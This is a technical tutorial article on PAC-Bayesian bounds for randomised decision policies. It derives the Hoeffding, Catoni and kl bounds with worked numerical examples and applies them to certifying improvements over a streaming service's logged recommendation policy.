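# PAC-Bayesian generalisation bounds for randomised policies: how tight they are and how to train on them without a validation set

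## What a guarantee for a randomised policy says

In statistical learning theory, a PAC-Bayesian bound limits, with high probability, how badly a randomised decision rule will do on new cases, using only the data that trained the rule. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", a phrase from the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. "Bayes" refers to two probability distributions over rules, one from before the data and one from after, an idea borrowed from Bayesian statistics. John Shawe-Taylor, Robert Williamson and David McAllester proved the first such bounds in the late 1990s, and most of the work since has concerned classifiers. Applications to decisions, such as which product to show or which treatment to give, were still relatively rare when *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (Flynn, Reeb and colleagues, 2022) surveyed them. More recently, *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation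 Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) computes such bounds for language models that check whether another model's answers are safe.

### The decision problem

Take a streaming service that shows each visitor one film on its front page. Whatever the service knows about the visitor is the context, $x$. The film it shows is the action, $a$. The cost, $c$, is −1 if the visitor watches the film to the end and 0 if not, so lower is better. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives, for each context, a probability for each available film, and its risk is the expected cost on a new visitor:

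$$R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\,[c(x,a)], \quad \text{with } a \text{ drawn from } \pi(\cdot\mid x).$$

If 30% of new visitors would finish the film that the policy picks for them, the risk is −0.30. Some authors, such as Flynn and colleagues, use rewards between 0 and 1 instead, and flipping the sign turns their lower bound on reward into an upper bound on cost. The set-up also fits medicine. In *PAC-Bayesian Reward-Certified Outcome Weighted Learning* (Ishikawa and Tamano, 2026), the context is a patient's characteristics, the action is one of two treatments, and the reward is a clinical outcome.

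The service already runs some policy, $\pi_0$, and has a log of $n$ visits. It would like a better policy without trying out bad ones on the public. From the log it can compute a candidate's empirical risk, $\hat R_n(\pi)$, which is an estimate of its risk. However, the log records only how visitors reacted to the film they were shown. Importance weights correct for this, but they make the estimates noisier and the bounds wider. To keep the arithmetic below simple, suppose the service knows how each past visitor would have reacted to every film.

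### A policy as a mixture of deterministic rules

PAC-Bayesian theory deals in distributions over rules, so the policy has to take that form. A deterministic rule assigns one film to each context. Say rule A picks a film in the genre the visitor watched last, and rule B picks the week's most popular film. The service puts 80% of the weight on A and 20% on B, draws one of the two afresh for each visitor, and follows it. For a visitor whose last film was a thriller, in a week when a comedy tops the chart, the service shows a thriller with probability 0.8 and the comedy with probability 0.2. For a visitor to whom both rules would show the comedy, the probability of the comedy is 1. In general, a distribution $Q$ over deterministic rules $d$ makes the policy

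$$\pi_Q(a\mid x) = \Pr_{d\sim Q}\,[d(x)=a].$$

A randomised policy's risk is the average of its rules' risks, weighted by how often it uses each rule. If rule A has risk −0.40 and rule B has risk −0.30, a policy that uses A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time has risk −0.38. PAC-Bayesian theory bounds the average risk of rules drawn from $Q$, so it also bounds the risk of the policy $\pi_Q$.

*PAC-Bayesian Offline Contextual Bandits With Guarantees* (Sakhi, Alquier and Chopin, 2023) proves that every policy is a mixture of deterministic rules, provided the set of rules is rich enough. The mixture is built by drawing an action for each context with the policy's own probabilities and writing the results in a table. Each completed table is a deterministic rule, and the distribution over tables reproduces the policy.

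The mixture need not be unique. Suppose there are only two kinds of visitor, and the policy shows each kind the thriller with probability 0.8 and the comedy with probability 0.2. Drawing the film independently for each kind gives four tables, with weights 0.64, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. Drawing one film for everyone gives two tables, with weights 0.8 and 0.2. The policy is the same, but the bound includes a penalty that depends on $Q$, so it can differ between the two mixtures.

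### Prior, posterior and the distance between them

The prior, $P$, is a distribution over rules that the service fixes before it sees the data that the bound uses. The posterior, $Q$, is the distribution it chooses afterwards. The service can choose any $Q$ by any method, so despite the names, Bayes' rule need not connect the two. London and Sandler (2018), in *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, point out that the prior must not depend on the training data but can have generated it, so the logging policy (the policy in use when the service recorded the data) can serve as the prior. How far $Q$ has moved from $P$ is then roughly how far the new policy departs from the one already running.

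The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures that movement:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \mathbb{E}_{d\sim Q}\left[\ln\frac{Q(d)}{P(d)}\right].$$

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. If the prior is 50/50 over rules A and B, the divergence is 0.19 nats for the 80/20 posterior and 0.69 for a posterior with all its weight on A. If the prior is spread evenly over a million rules, the divergence is 13.8 for a posterior with all its weight on one of them. The divergence is zero when $Q$ equals $P$, and infinite when $Q$ puts weight where $P$ had none.

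That last property is why these guarantees so often concern randomised rules. If the prior is a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian over the parameters of a scoring function, each single parameter value has prior probability zero and so an infinite penalty, while a posterior with some spread has a finite one. Lamb and colleagues avoid the randomness by rounding their model's trained parameters to a finite set of values, so that one fixed judge has a positive prior probability.

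### Reading a bound term by term

One of the simplest PAC-Bayes bounds, which goes back to McAllester, appears in Aouali (2026), in *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*. For losses on a scale of length one, with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $Q$ at once,

$$R(\pi_Q) \;\le\; \hat R_n(\pi_Q) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Textbooks state the guarantee for losses between 0 and 1. Sakhi and colleagues add 1 to every cost so that it also applies to costs between −1 and 0.

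The phrase "with probability at least $1-\delta$" refers to the random draw of the data. If the service repeatedly collected logs from the same population of visitors, then with $\delta = 0.05$ the inequality would hold for at least 95% of the logs. For the one log it has, the inequality either holds or fails, and nobody can tell which.

Under the guarantee, a randomised policy's risk is at most its empirical risk plus a penalty. The service wants to know the risk but can't compute it directly, so it computes the empirical risk and the penalty to get an upper limit.

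The penalty grows with the KL divergence and shrinks with the number of examples. With $\delta = 0.05$ and 10,000 visits, it is 0.054 for a posterior 50 nats from the prior and 0.159 for one at 500 nats. With a million visits, the penalty at 50 nats falls to 0.0055. The failure probability $\delta$ has less effect because it appears inside a logarithm, and at 10,000 visits the whole term $\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)$ is 8.3 nats.

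*For all $Q$ at once.* This clause does most of the work.

### Why the bound survives a search and a confidence interval does not

An ordinary confidence bound for one fixed rule is far tighter, but it holds only if the service picked the rule without looking at the data, which excludes any trained rule. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) derives the standard bound, under which the rule's risk exceeds its empirical risk by at most $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. With 10,000 visits and $\delta = 0.05$, that is 0.012.

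Suppose a million rules all have a true risk of exactly −0.30, and their results on the log are independent. The lowest empirical risk among them will be about −0.322. A service that picks that rule and adds 0.012 concludes that the rule's true risk is at most −0.310, which is false. Each interval was sound on its own, but picking the rule with the lowest empirical risk selected one of the few intervals that had failed.

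To fix this, we require all the bounds to hold at once. With a finite number $M$ of rules, splitting the failure probability evenly among them (a union bound) replaces $\ln(1/\delta)$ by $\ln(M/\delta)$. For the million rules, the margin rises from 0.012 to 0.029 and the conclusion becomes "at most −0.293", which is true. Alquier attributes the extra $\ln M$ to learning which of the $M$ rules is best. PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea to infinite sets of rules by replacing $\ln M$ with the KL divergence. For a uniform prior over the million rules and a posterior on just one, the divergence is exactly $\ln M$, and the bound above gives a margin of 0.033, slightly larger than the union bound's 0.029.

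The order of the words matters. "For each $Q$, with probability 95%, the inequality holds" allows a different set of unlucky logs for each $Q$, and a search will find the $Q$ for which the present log is unlucky. "With probability 95%, for all $Q$, the inequality holds" means there is a single set of unlucky logs. For any log outside that set, the inequality holds for every $Q$, including the one the service ends up with. The service can therefore try a thousand posteriors, or train by gradient descent on the right-hand side, and the value at the minimum is still a valid guarantee for the trained policy.

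Only $Q$ may be chosen after seeing the log. If the service adjusts $P$ to suit the log, the guarantee no longer holds. Lamb and colleagues choose among $K$ configurations of their judge after seeing the data, but they add the $\lceil \log_2 K \rceil$ bits needed to record the choice, which raises the bound.

A learned policy's certificate is the numerical value of a valid bound on its risk, such as "risk at most −0.346, with probability 95%". A bound is vacuous if it is no tighter than the limit that holds by definition. For costs between −1 and 0, any bound of 0 or more is vacuous.

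The usual alternative to this kind of certificate is to hold some data back. People use a validation set to choose settings, such as how strongly to penalise departures from the logging policy, and a test set to measure the final policy. An ordinary confidence bound is valid on the test set because the policy was fixed before anyone looked at that data. But holding data back leaves less for training. Sakhi and colleagues also object that earlier methods for learning from logged decisions penalised departures from the logging policy because risk estimates from logs are unreliable, and then used the same unreliable estimates on a validation set to choose the size of the penalty.

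### Guaranteed improvement

A service that already has a working policy cares less about the risk itself than about whether the new policy beats the old one. Write $U(\pi)$ for the bound's value at a policy $\pi$. Sakhi and colleagues define the guaranteed improvement as

$$\mathrm{GI}(\pi) = R(\pi_0) - U(\pi),$$

the current policy's risk minus the bound's value for the new policy. With probability at least $1-\delta$ the true improvement, $R(\pi_0) - R(\pi)$, is at least this large. Since $R(\pi_0)$ does not depend on the new policy, minimising the bound also maximises the guaranteed improvement. The rule that follows is short: find the policy with the lowest bound, deploy it if its guaranteed improvement is positive, and otherwise keep the old policy and collect more data. If the service repeats the attempt as the log grows, each attempt brings its own failure probability, and these add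 up.

Suppose the current policy has risk −0.30 and the service has 10,000 visits. Three candidates each have an empirical risk of −0.40 and a true risk of −0.39, which the service doesn't know. They differ only in their distance from the prior.

| KL divergence (nats) | Penalty | Bound on risk | Guaranteed improvement | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.054 | −0.346 | 0.046 | deploy |
| 500 | 0.159 | −0.241 | −0.059 | keep the old policy |
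| 3,500 | 0.419 | 0.019 (vacuous) | −0.319 | keep the old policy |

All three would perform equally well in use, but the rule accepts only one. A loose bound on a good policy has the same effect as a large divergence. The bound is still valid, and following it never causes the service to make a mistake, but it doesn't improve anything.

The −0.30 is an estimate, the average cost in the log, and Sakhi and colleagues note that its error is of order $1/\sqrt n$. The error is small but not always negligible. If the service splits its 5% evenly between the two statements, the current policy's risk could be as low as −0.314, and the first candidate's guaranteed improvement falls from 0.046 to 0.032. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) instead bounds the difference between the two policies directly. Its procedure splits the data, learns a candidate on one part, and adopts it only if a lower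 confidence limit on its advantage over the baseline, computed on the other part, is above zero. The limit relies on a normal approximation, so it is less exact for small samples, and the split leaves less data for each step.

Loose bounds would also have kept good policies from being deployed in experiments. Sakhi and colleagues turned four labelled datasets into decision problems, where the action is to guess a label and a correct guess has a cost of −1. They minimised a slightly tightened version of London and Sandler's bound over two classes of policy, with logging policies that ranged from nearly uniform to sharply peaked. The lowest value they reached was above the current policy's risk in every case, so the rule would never have deployed a new policy, and on some datasets the bound was vacuous. Tighter bounds on the same problems guaranteed an improvement in most cases, and one did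 so in every case.

*Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning* (Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues, 2024) reports a related experiment that measured how often both kinds of mistake occur. The task was to choose among four policies: a faulty current one, an ideal one, and two learned from the logs. The bounds were for fixed policies, on data separate from the training data, so they are not PAC-Bayes bounds, but the logic of the choice is the same. In 110 trials, choosing the policy with the best plain estimate gave one worse than the current policy 11 times with standard importance weighting and 10 times with a normalised version. Choosing by upper bound never did, but the loosest bound also never led to the ideal policy, while the tightest led to it 86 times.

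## How the bounds are derived

A loose bound can keep a service from deploying a good policy, and the looseness enters at identifiable steps of the proof. Nearly all PAC-Bayes bounds are derived in the same five steps and differ mainly in the first, which limits how much a fixed rule's average loss on the data can differ from its true risk.

The proofs use losses between 0 and 1, so we add 1 to every cost. A policy with a risk of −0.90 on the cost scale then has a risk of 0.10 on the loss scale. We write $R(d)$ for the expected loss of a deterministic rule $d$, and $\hat R_n(d)$ for its average loss on the $n$ examples. The examples are independent draws from one population, and $\mathbb{E}_S$ is the average over all the samples the service might have drawn.

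### From one fixed rule to every posterior

The easiest complete proof to follow is the one in Alquier's tutorial. Take one rule $d$ and one number $\lambda > 0$, and fix both before looking at the data. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded independent quantities, gives

$$\mathbb{E}_S\left[e^{\lambda (R(d) - \hat R_n(d))}\right] \;\le\; e^{\lambda^2/(8n)}.$$

The left side is called an exponential moment. The exponential gives much more weight to large gaps between true and empirical risk, so a bound on its average means large gaps must be rare. This step requires independent examples, bounded losses and a rule chosen without looking at the sample.

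The inequality holds for each rule separately, so it also holds on average over rules drawn from the prior:

$$\mathbb{E}_{d\sim P}\,\mathbb{E}_S\left[e^{\lambda (R(d) - \hat R_n(d))}\right] \;\le\; e^{\lambda^2/(8n)}.$$

We then swap the two averages so that the average over samples is on the outside. Flynn and colleagues justify the swap with Tonelli's theorem, which lets us average a non-negative quantity in either order. The theorem applies only because $P$ does not depend on the sample.

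The step would fail if $P$ depended on the sample. In the earlier example, a million equally good rules each have a true risk of −0.30, or 0.70 as a loss, and the log has 10,000 visits. If the service let $P$ put all its weight on whichever rule did best on the log, that rule's empirical loss would be about 0.678. With $\lambda = 1000$, the exponential would then typically be around $e^{22}$, far above Hoeffding's limit of $e^{12.5}$.

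So far everything concerns rules drawn from $P$, and the service wants a statement about $Q$. The change of measure connects the two. For any bounded function $h$ of the rule,

$$\ln \mathbb{E}_{d\sim P}\left[e^{h(d)}\right] \;=\; \sup_Q \left\{ \mathbb{E}_{d\sim Q}[h(d)] - \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) \right\}.$$

The proof takes two lines. Let $P_h$ be the prior reweighted by $e^{h}$, that is, $P_h(d) = P(d)\,e^{h(d)} / \mathbb{E}_P[e^{h}]$. Writing out the definition of the divergence gives

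$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P_h) = \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) - \mathbb{E}_Q[h] + \ln \mathbb{E}_P[e^{h}].$$

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. So the left side of the change of measure is at least $\mathbb{E}_Q[h] - \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ for every $Q$, with equality at $Q = P_h$. Alquier credits the formula to Kullback for finite sets and to Donsker and Varadhan for the general case.

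Suppose the prior is 50/50 over rules A and B, with $h(A) = 2$ and $h(B) = 0$. The left side is then 1.43. Shifting weight from the prior towards A raises the average of $h$ but also increases the divergence. A posterior with all its weight on A has the highest average, 2, but subtracting its divergence of 0.69 leaves 1.31. The 80/20 posterior gives $1.6 - 0.19 = 1.41$. The best posterior is 88/12, which gives 1.43, equal to the left side.

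Put $h(d) = \lambda(R(d) - \hat R_n(d))$ into the formula, and the inequality becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_S\left[\exp\left(\sup_Q\left\{\lambda\big(R(\pi_Q) - \hat R_n(\pi_Q)\big) - \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\right\}\right)\right] \;\le\; e^{\lambda^2/(8n)}.$$

The supremum is inside the average over samples, so it is taken over $Q$ separately for each sample. It therefore accounts for the worst $Q$ for that sample and covers whatever $Q$ a training algorithm returns. This is why the bound is said to hold "for all $Q$ at once".

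The last step is Markov's inequality: a non-negative quantity whose average is at most $M$ exceeds $M/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. Apply it to the exponential, take logarithms and rearrange. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $Q$ at once,

$$R(\pi_Q) \;\le\; \hat R_n(\pi_Q) + \frac{\lambda}{8n} + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda}.$$

The parameter $\lambda$ determines how much each nat of KL divergence from the prior adds to the bound. A larger $\lambda$ reduces that amount but increases the term $\lambda/(8n)$, which is the same for every posterior. Like $P$, $\lambda$ has to be fixed before the service collects the data, because the proof starts from one particular $\lambda$.

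### The Catoni bound

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the loss, so it makes the same allowance for a rule that errs 1% of the time as for one that errs half the time, although the first rule's average loss fluctuates only a fifth as much. Catoni's *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* (2007) instead uses the exact exponential moment of a yes-or-no loss. Earlier versions of the work used Bernstein's inequality, an approximation that accounts for the variance, but Catoni found the exact moment both simpler and tighter.

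The derivation needs one picture. Plot $e^{-\beta \ell}$ against the loss $\ell$, for some fixed $\beta > 0$. The curve is convex, so between $\ell = 0$ and $\ell = 1$ it never rises above the straight line that joins its two ends, which is $1 - (1-e^{-\beta})\ell$. Averaging over examples gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\beta \ell}\right] \;\le\; 1 - (1 - e^{-\beta})\,R(d),$$

with equality if the loss is always 0 or 1. The $n$ examples are independent, so the moment for the whole sample is at most the $n$th power of the right side. To tidy this up, define

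$$F_\beta(p) = -\ln\left(1 - (1-e^{-\beta})\,p\right),$$

and the first step of the proof becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_S\left[\exp\left(n\left[F_\beta(R(d)) - \beta \hat R_n(d)\right]\right)\right] \;\le\; 1.$$

The other four steps go through as before, now with the expression in the exponent as $h$. They produce a limit on the average of $F_\beta(R(d))$ over rules drawn from $Q$. Because $F_\beta$ is convex, its value at the average risk is no larger than its average value (Jensen's inequality), so the same limit applies to $F_\beta(R(\pi_Q))$. Solving for the risk gives the Catoni bound. Write $r$ for $\hat R_n(\pi_Q)$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $Q$ at once,

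$$R(\pi_Q) \;\le\; \frac{1 - \exp\left(-\beta r - \dfrac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}\right)}{1 - e^{-\beta}}.$$

Catoni writes $\lambda/N$ where this formula has $\beta$, so $\beta = 0.5$ with 1,000 examples is the same as $\lambda = 500$.

Since $1 - e^{-x}$ is at most $x$, the bound is itself no larger than

$$\frac{\beta}{1-e^{-\beta}}\left[r + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln(1/\delta)}{n\beta}\right].$$

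This version is slightly looser and easier to read. It multiplies the empirical risk by a constant greater than 1 (1.27 at $\beta = 0.5$) and adds a divergence term that shrinks like $1/n$.

### One theorem behind the family

Hoeffding's version looks at the plain difference between true and empirical risk, and Catoni's looks at $F_\beta(R) - \beta \hat R_n$. The last four steps hardly care which comparison we use. Germain, Lacasse and colleagues, in *PAC-Bayesian Learning of Linear Classifiers* (2009), turned this observation into a general theorem that contains all the PAC-Bayes risk bounds known at the time as particular cases. Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, give it in the following form. Fix any convex function $\Delta(q,p)$ that compares an empirical risk $q$ with a true risk $p$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,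 for all $Q$ at once,

$$\Delta\big(\hat R_n(\pi_Q),\, R(\pi_Q)\big) \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\left[\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln\frac{I_\Delta(n)}{\delta}\right],$$

where

$$I_\Delta(n) = \sup_{p\in[0,1]} \sum_{k=0}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}\, e^{n\Delta(k/n,\,p)}.$$

The sum is the exponential moment for a rule that errs with probability $p$, with each possible number of errors $k$ weighted by its probability. The supremum takes the worst case over $p$ because the true risk is unknown. A new bound comes from choosing a $\Delta$, computing or upper-bounding $I_\Delta(n)$, and solving the inequality for the true risk.

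Because $\Delta$ is convex, we can replace any loss between 0 and 1 by a yes-or-no loss with the same mean without making the moment smaller, so the binomial sum covers both kinds of loss. For the same reason, we can move the average over $Q$ inside $\Delta$, as in the last step of Catoni's derivation.

With $\Delta(q,p) = F_\beta(p) - \beta q$, the factor $I_\Delta(n)$ is exactly 1 and the theorem gives the Catoni bound.

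### The PAC-Bayes-kl bound and its looser forms

A natural comparison is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one that comes up heads with probability $q$ and one with probability $p$:

$$\mathrm{kl}(q,p) = q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

With $\Delta = \mathrm{kl}$ the unknown risk disappears from the sum. The probability of $k$ errors contains the factor $p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$, and $e^{n\,\mathrm{kl}(k/n,\,p)}$ has the same factor in its denominator. What remains depends only on $n$ (with $0^0$ read as 1):

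$$I_{\mathrm{kl}}(n) = n^{-n}\sum_{k=0}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,k^k\,(n-k)^{n-k}.$$

Maurer (2013), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, a paper that first circulated in 2004, proves that this sum is at most $2\sqrt n$ for $n \ge 8$. Smaller samples satisfy the same limit, as a numerical check confirms. The result is the PAC-Bayes-kl bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $Q$ at once,

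$$\mathrm{kl}\big(r,\, R(\pi_Q)\big) \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{n}.$$

This bound has no parameter to choose, but it includes the extra term $\ln(2\sqrt n)$, which is 4.1 nats for 1,000 examples and 5.3 for 10,000.

The bound limits a divergence, so the limit on the risk is the largest $p$ for which $\mathrm{kl}(r,p)$ is no greater than the right side. There is no formula for this $p$, but $\mathrm{kl}(r,p)$ increases steadily as $p$ moves up from $r$, so bisection can find it. Bisection starts with the interval from $r$ to 1, tests the midpoint, keeps the half that contains the crossing, and repeats. Twenty halvings give $p$ to within about one millionth.

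People often prefer a formula, and they get one by replacing kl with something smaller and simpler. Write $x$ for the right side of the kl bound. Pinsker's inequality, $\mathrm{kl}(q,p) \ge 2(p-q)^2$, gives

$$R(\pi_Q) \;\le\; r + \sqrt{x/2},$$

which is the square-root bound that the streaming service used above. David McAllester's first bound for a general set of rules had this shape with larger constants, so the name "McAllester's bound" often refers to it. Lecture notes from the University of Washington derive another form, which they credit to a 2003 paper by McAllester. They use $\mathrm{kl}(q,p) \ge (p-q)^2/(2p)$ for $p > q$ and arrive at

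$$R(\pi_Q) \;\le\; r + \sqrt{2 r x} + 2x.$$

The difference matters when the empirical risk is small. Suppose a policy makes no errors on 1,000 examples, its divergence is 10 nats and $\delta$ is 0.05. The Pinsker form bounds its risk by 0.093, the 2003 form by 0.034, and exact inversion by 0.017. At $r = 0$ the last two shrink like $1/n$, while the Pinsker form shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ whatever $r$ is. Alquier stresses this for neural networks, which often fit their training data perfectly.

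Exact inversion tightens the bound only slightly when the loss is near the middle of its range. The streaming service's first candidate had an empirical risk of −0.40, or 0.60 as a loss, and a divergence of 50 nats over 10,000 visits. Exact inversion lowers its penalty only from 0.054 to 0.052. A recommender whose visitors finish the film 40% of the time will therefore benefit much less from it than a classifier that is right 90% of the time.

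### A worked example, and the history it retraces

In an example with $n = 1000$, an empirical risk of 0.10, a divergence of 10 nats and $\delta = 0.05$, the term $\ln(1/\delta)$ is 3.00 and $\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)$ is 7.14.

For the kl bound, $x = (10 + 7.14)/1000 = 0.01714$. The Pinsker form adds $\sqrt{0.01714/2} = 0.093$ to the empirical risk of 0.10, giving 0.193. Exact inversion gives 0.164, since $\mathrm{kl}(0.10,\,0.1645)$ is 0.0172, just above $x$.

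For the Catoni bound with $\beta = 0.5$, fixed in advance, the exponent is $-0.05 - 0.0130 = -0.0630$. The numerator is $1 - e^{-0.0630} = 0.0611$ and the denominator is $1 - e^{-0.5} = 0.3935$, so the bound is 0.155. On the cost scale, this is an upper bound of −0.845 on the risk of a policy whose empirical risk is −0.90.

The same example shows how the bounds improved over time.

| Bound | Value at $n=1000$, $r=0.10$, KL = 10, $\delta=0.05$ |
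|---|---|
| McAllester's bound of 1999 | 0.238 |
| Pinsker form of the current kl bound | 0.193 |
| Hoeffding-based bound with $\lambda = 322$ | 0.181 |
| kl bound with the older $\ln(2n)$ term, inverted | 0.172 |
| kl bound with $\ln(2\sqrt n)$, inverted | 0.164 |
| Catoni bound with $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.155 |

McAllester's 1998 paper covered finite and countable sets of rules, and the 1999 one extended the result to general sets. Its penalty, as Alquier gives it, is

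$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln(1/\delta) + \tfrac{5}{2}\ln n + 8}{2n-1}}.$$

In the example, the last two terms in the numerator add up to 25 nats, two and a half times the divergence. In 2001, John Langford and Matthias Seeger replaced the squared difference with the kl comparison. Maurer set out to improve the version with $\ln(2n)$ in the numerator and $n-1$ in the denominator.

Maurer's change roughly halved the logarithm. Its effect on the divergence looks small, but its effect on the failure probability is large. With 10,000 examples, a bound that the older theorem guaranteed with a failure probability of 1 in 100 now holds with a failure probability of less than 1 in 10,000. Maurer also shows that the moment is at least $\sqrt n$ for yes-or-no losses, so removing the logarithm altogether would need a quite different proof. Maurer considers Markov's inequality the loosest remaining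 step.

Catoni's monograph appeared in 2007, and Germain and colleagues published their general theorem in 2009. Some researchers missed this work, and Alquier recalls quite often having to reject conference papers because they proved known bounds again or proposed weaker ones. He thinks many of Catoni's techniques are still neglected.

If the service had fixed a single rule before seeing any data, the divergence would be zero and the corresponding bound at $r = 0.10$ would be 0.125. In this example, learning that adds 10 nats of divergence raises Catoni's bound by about 0.03.

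### Why nobody may simply pick the best β

The Catoni bound is the tightest in the comparison above partly because $\beta = 0.5$ is almost ideal for these values of $r$ and KL. A service that has to fix $\beta$ in advance might use a worse value.

| $\beta$ | Catoni bound |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.239 |
| 0.25 | 0.169 |
| 0.5 | 0.155 |
| 1 | 0.169 |
| 2 | 0.222 |

Any $\beta$ between about 0.28 and 0.89 gives a tighter bound than the kl bound's 0.164, but a $\beta$ guessed five times too small gives a looser bound than McAllester's original.

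It is tempting to compute the bound for many values of $\beta$ and report the lowest. The result has a neat form. For given $q$ and $p$ with $p > q$, calculus shows that $F_\beta(p) - \beta q$ is largest at

$$\beta^* = \ln\frac{p(1-q)}{q(1-p)},$$

and substituting this value back gives exactly $\mathrm{kl}(q,p)$. So a risk $p$ satisfies every Catoni inequality at once just when

$$\mathrm{kl}(r,p) \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

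This is the PAC-Bayes-kl bound without its $\ln(2\sqrt n)$. In the example $\beta^*$ is 0.503, and both routes give 0.1552.

Foong and colleagues call this minimisation "illegal". It invalidates the bound for the same reason that searching over policies invalidates an ordinary confidence interval. The proof uses Markov's inequality to limit the probability of failure for each $\beta$ separately, but it does not limit the probability that at least one of the bounds fails.

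Since $\mathrm{kl}(q,p)$ is the largest of all the Catoni comparisons, the kl bound implies that every Catoni bound holds simultaneously, provided that $\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)$ replaces $\ln(1/\delta)$ in each. The service may then choose $\beta$ after seeing the data, and minimising over $\beta$ recovers the kl bound. The larger logarithm makes each Catoni bound looser than it would be with $\beta$ fixed in advance. Other methods add a smaller term, such as Catoni's own remedy, a union bound over a grid of $\beta$ values.

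For one rule fixed in advance, searching for the best $\beta$ adds no penalty to the bound, as Catoni proves early in the monograph. The rule's true risk does not vary with the sample, so neither does the $\beta$ that makes the inequality hardest to satisfy. If the inequality holds at that $\beta$, it holds at all of them. In Catoni's example, a rule makes errors on 20% of 1,000 examples. At 99% confidence its true error rate is at most 24.02%, and the best $\beta$ is 0.234. Once $Q$ depends on the sample, so does $R(\pi_Q)$, and the argument no longer applies. Foong and colleagues left open whether the minimised bound still holds in that case.

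### The Gibbs posterior

With $\beta$ fixed, the Catoni bound depends on $Q$ only through $n\beta\,\hat R_n(\pi_Q) + \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$, and it increases with that sum. The change of measure with $h(d) = -n\beta \hat R_n(d)$ identifies the minimiser among all distributions:

$$Q^*(d) = \frac{P(d)\,e^{-n\beta \hat R_n(d)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{d\sim P}\left[e^{-n\beta\hat R_n(d)}\right].$$

This is the Gibbs posterior, named after a distribution of the same form that describes particles at a given temperature in statistical mechanics. Catoni therefore calls $\lambda = n\beta$ an inverse temperature. At high temperature the posterior stays close to the prior, and as the temperature falls it concentrates on the rules with the lowest empirical risk.

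For losses of 0 or 1, $n\hat R_n(d)$ is the number of errors that rule $d$ made, so each additional error multiplies the rule's weight by $e^{-\beta}$, which is 0.61 at $\beta = 0.5$. If rule A made 100 errors in 1,000 examples and rule B made 102, a 50/50 prior becomes a 73/27 posterior. If B made 120, its weight falls to about 1 in 22,000. The posterior therefore spreads its weight across rules that the data can barely separate and gives almost none to those that are clearly worse.

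At the Gibbs posterior the bound simplifies to

$$R(\pi_{Q^*}) \;\le\; \frac{1 - (\delta Z)^{1/n}}{1 - e^{-\beta}},$$

so the whole certificate comes down to one number, $Z$: the average, over rules drawn from the prior, of the weight that their errors leave them. A prior that already favours good rules gives a larger $Z$ and a lower bound.

If a service deploys the Gibbs posterior, $\beta$ is part of the policy, and Alquier warns that a poor choice then hurts performance as well as the certificate. When the Catoni bound is used only to certify a policy trained by some other method, a badly chosen $\beta$ weakens the certificate but doesn't change the policy.

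Several familiar methods for learning policies have this form. Flynn and colleagues consider the simplest decision problem, which has no context, so each deterministic rule is just an action. If the prior is the logging policy, the Gibbs posterior maximises estimated reward minus a penalty for moving away from that policy. The reinforcement learning algorithms relative entropy policy search, trust region policy optimisation and proximal policy optimisation build on the same principle. If the prior is uniform, the penalty becomes a bonus for randomness, as in maximum entropy methods.

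Computing $Z$ is easy when the set of rules is small enough to list. For a neural network's parameters, it means averaging over an enormous space in which almost every rule is bad. People therefore either draw approximate samples from the Gibbs posterior by Monte Carlo methods or restrict $Q$ to a convenient family, usually Gaussian distributions, whose parameters can be found by minimising the bound numerically. Both methods only approximate the Gibbs posterior, but restricting $Q$ leaves the guarantee valid because the bound holds for every $Q$.

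The bounds so far apply to a policy that draws a new rule for every visitor. A service might prefer to draw one rule from $Q$ and keep it. Catoni proves a bound for this case too, by stopping the proof before the supremum and reweighting from $P$ to $Q$ directly. The bound has the same form, with the drawn rule's own empirical risk in place of $r$ and $\ln(Q(d)/P(d))$ in place of the divergence. For the 80/20 posterior and the 50/50 prior, that term is 0.47 nats if the draw is A and −0.92 if it is B, and its average under $Q$ is the divergence, 0.19. The failure probability covers the draw as well as the sample, and the guarantee applies to one learning procedure instead of to all posteriors at once. For the Gibbs posterior the two bounds have the same value, because a rule with more errors has a correspondingly smaller weight.

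## Bounds for policies learned from logged decisions

The calculations so far have assumed that the streaming service knows how each past visitor would have reacted to every film. A real log holds only the reaction to the film shown, so the service can't compute the empirical risk of a rule that would have shown a different film. It needs to estimate that risk from the reactions it observed, using an estimator that works in a PAC-Bayes bound.

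### Importance weighting and its price

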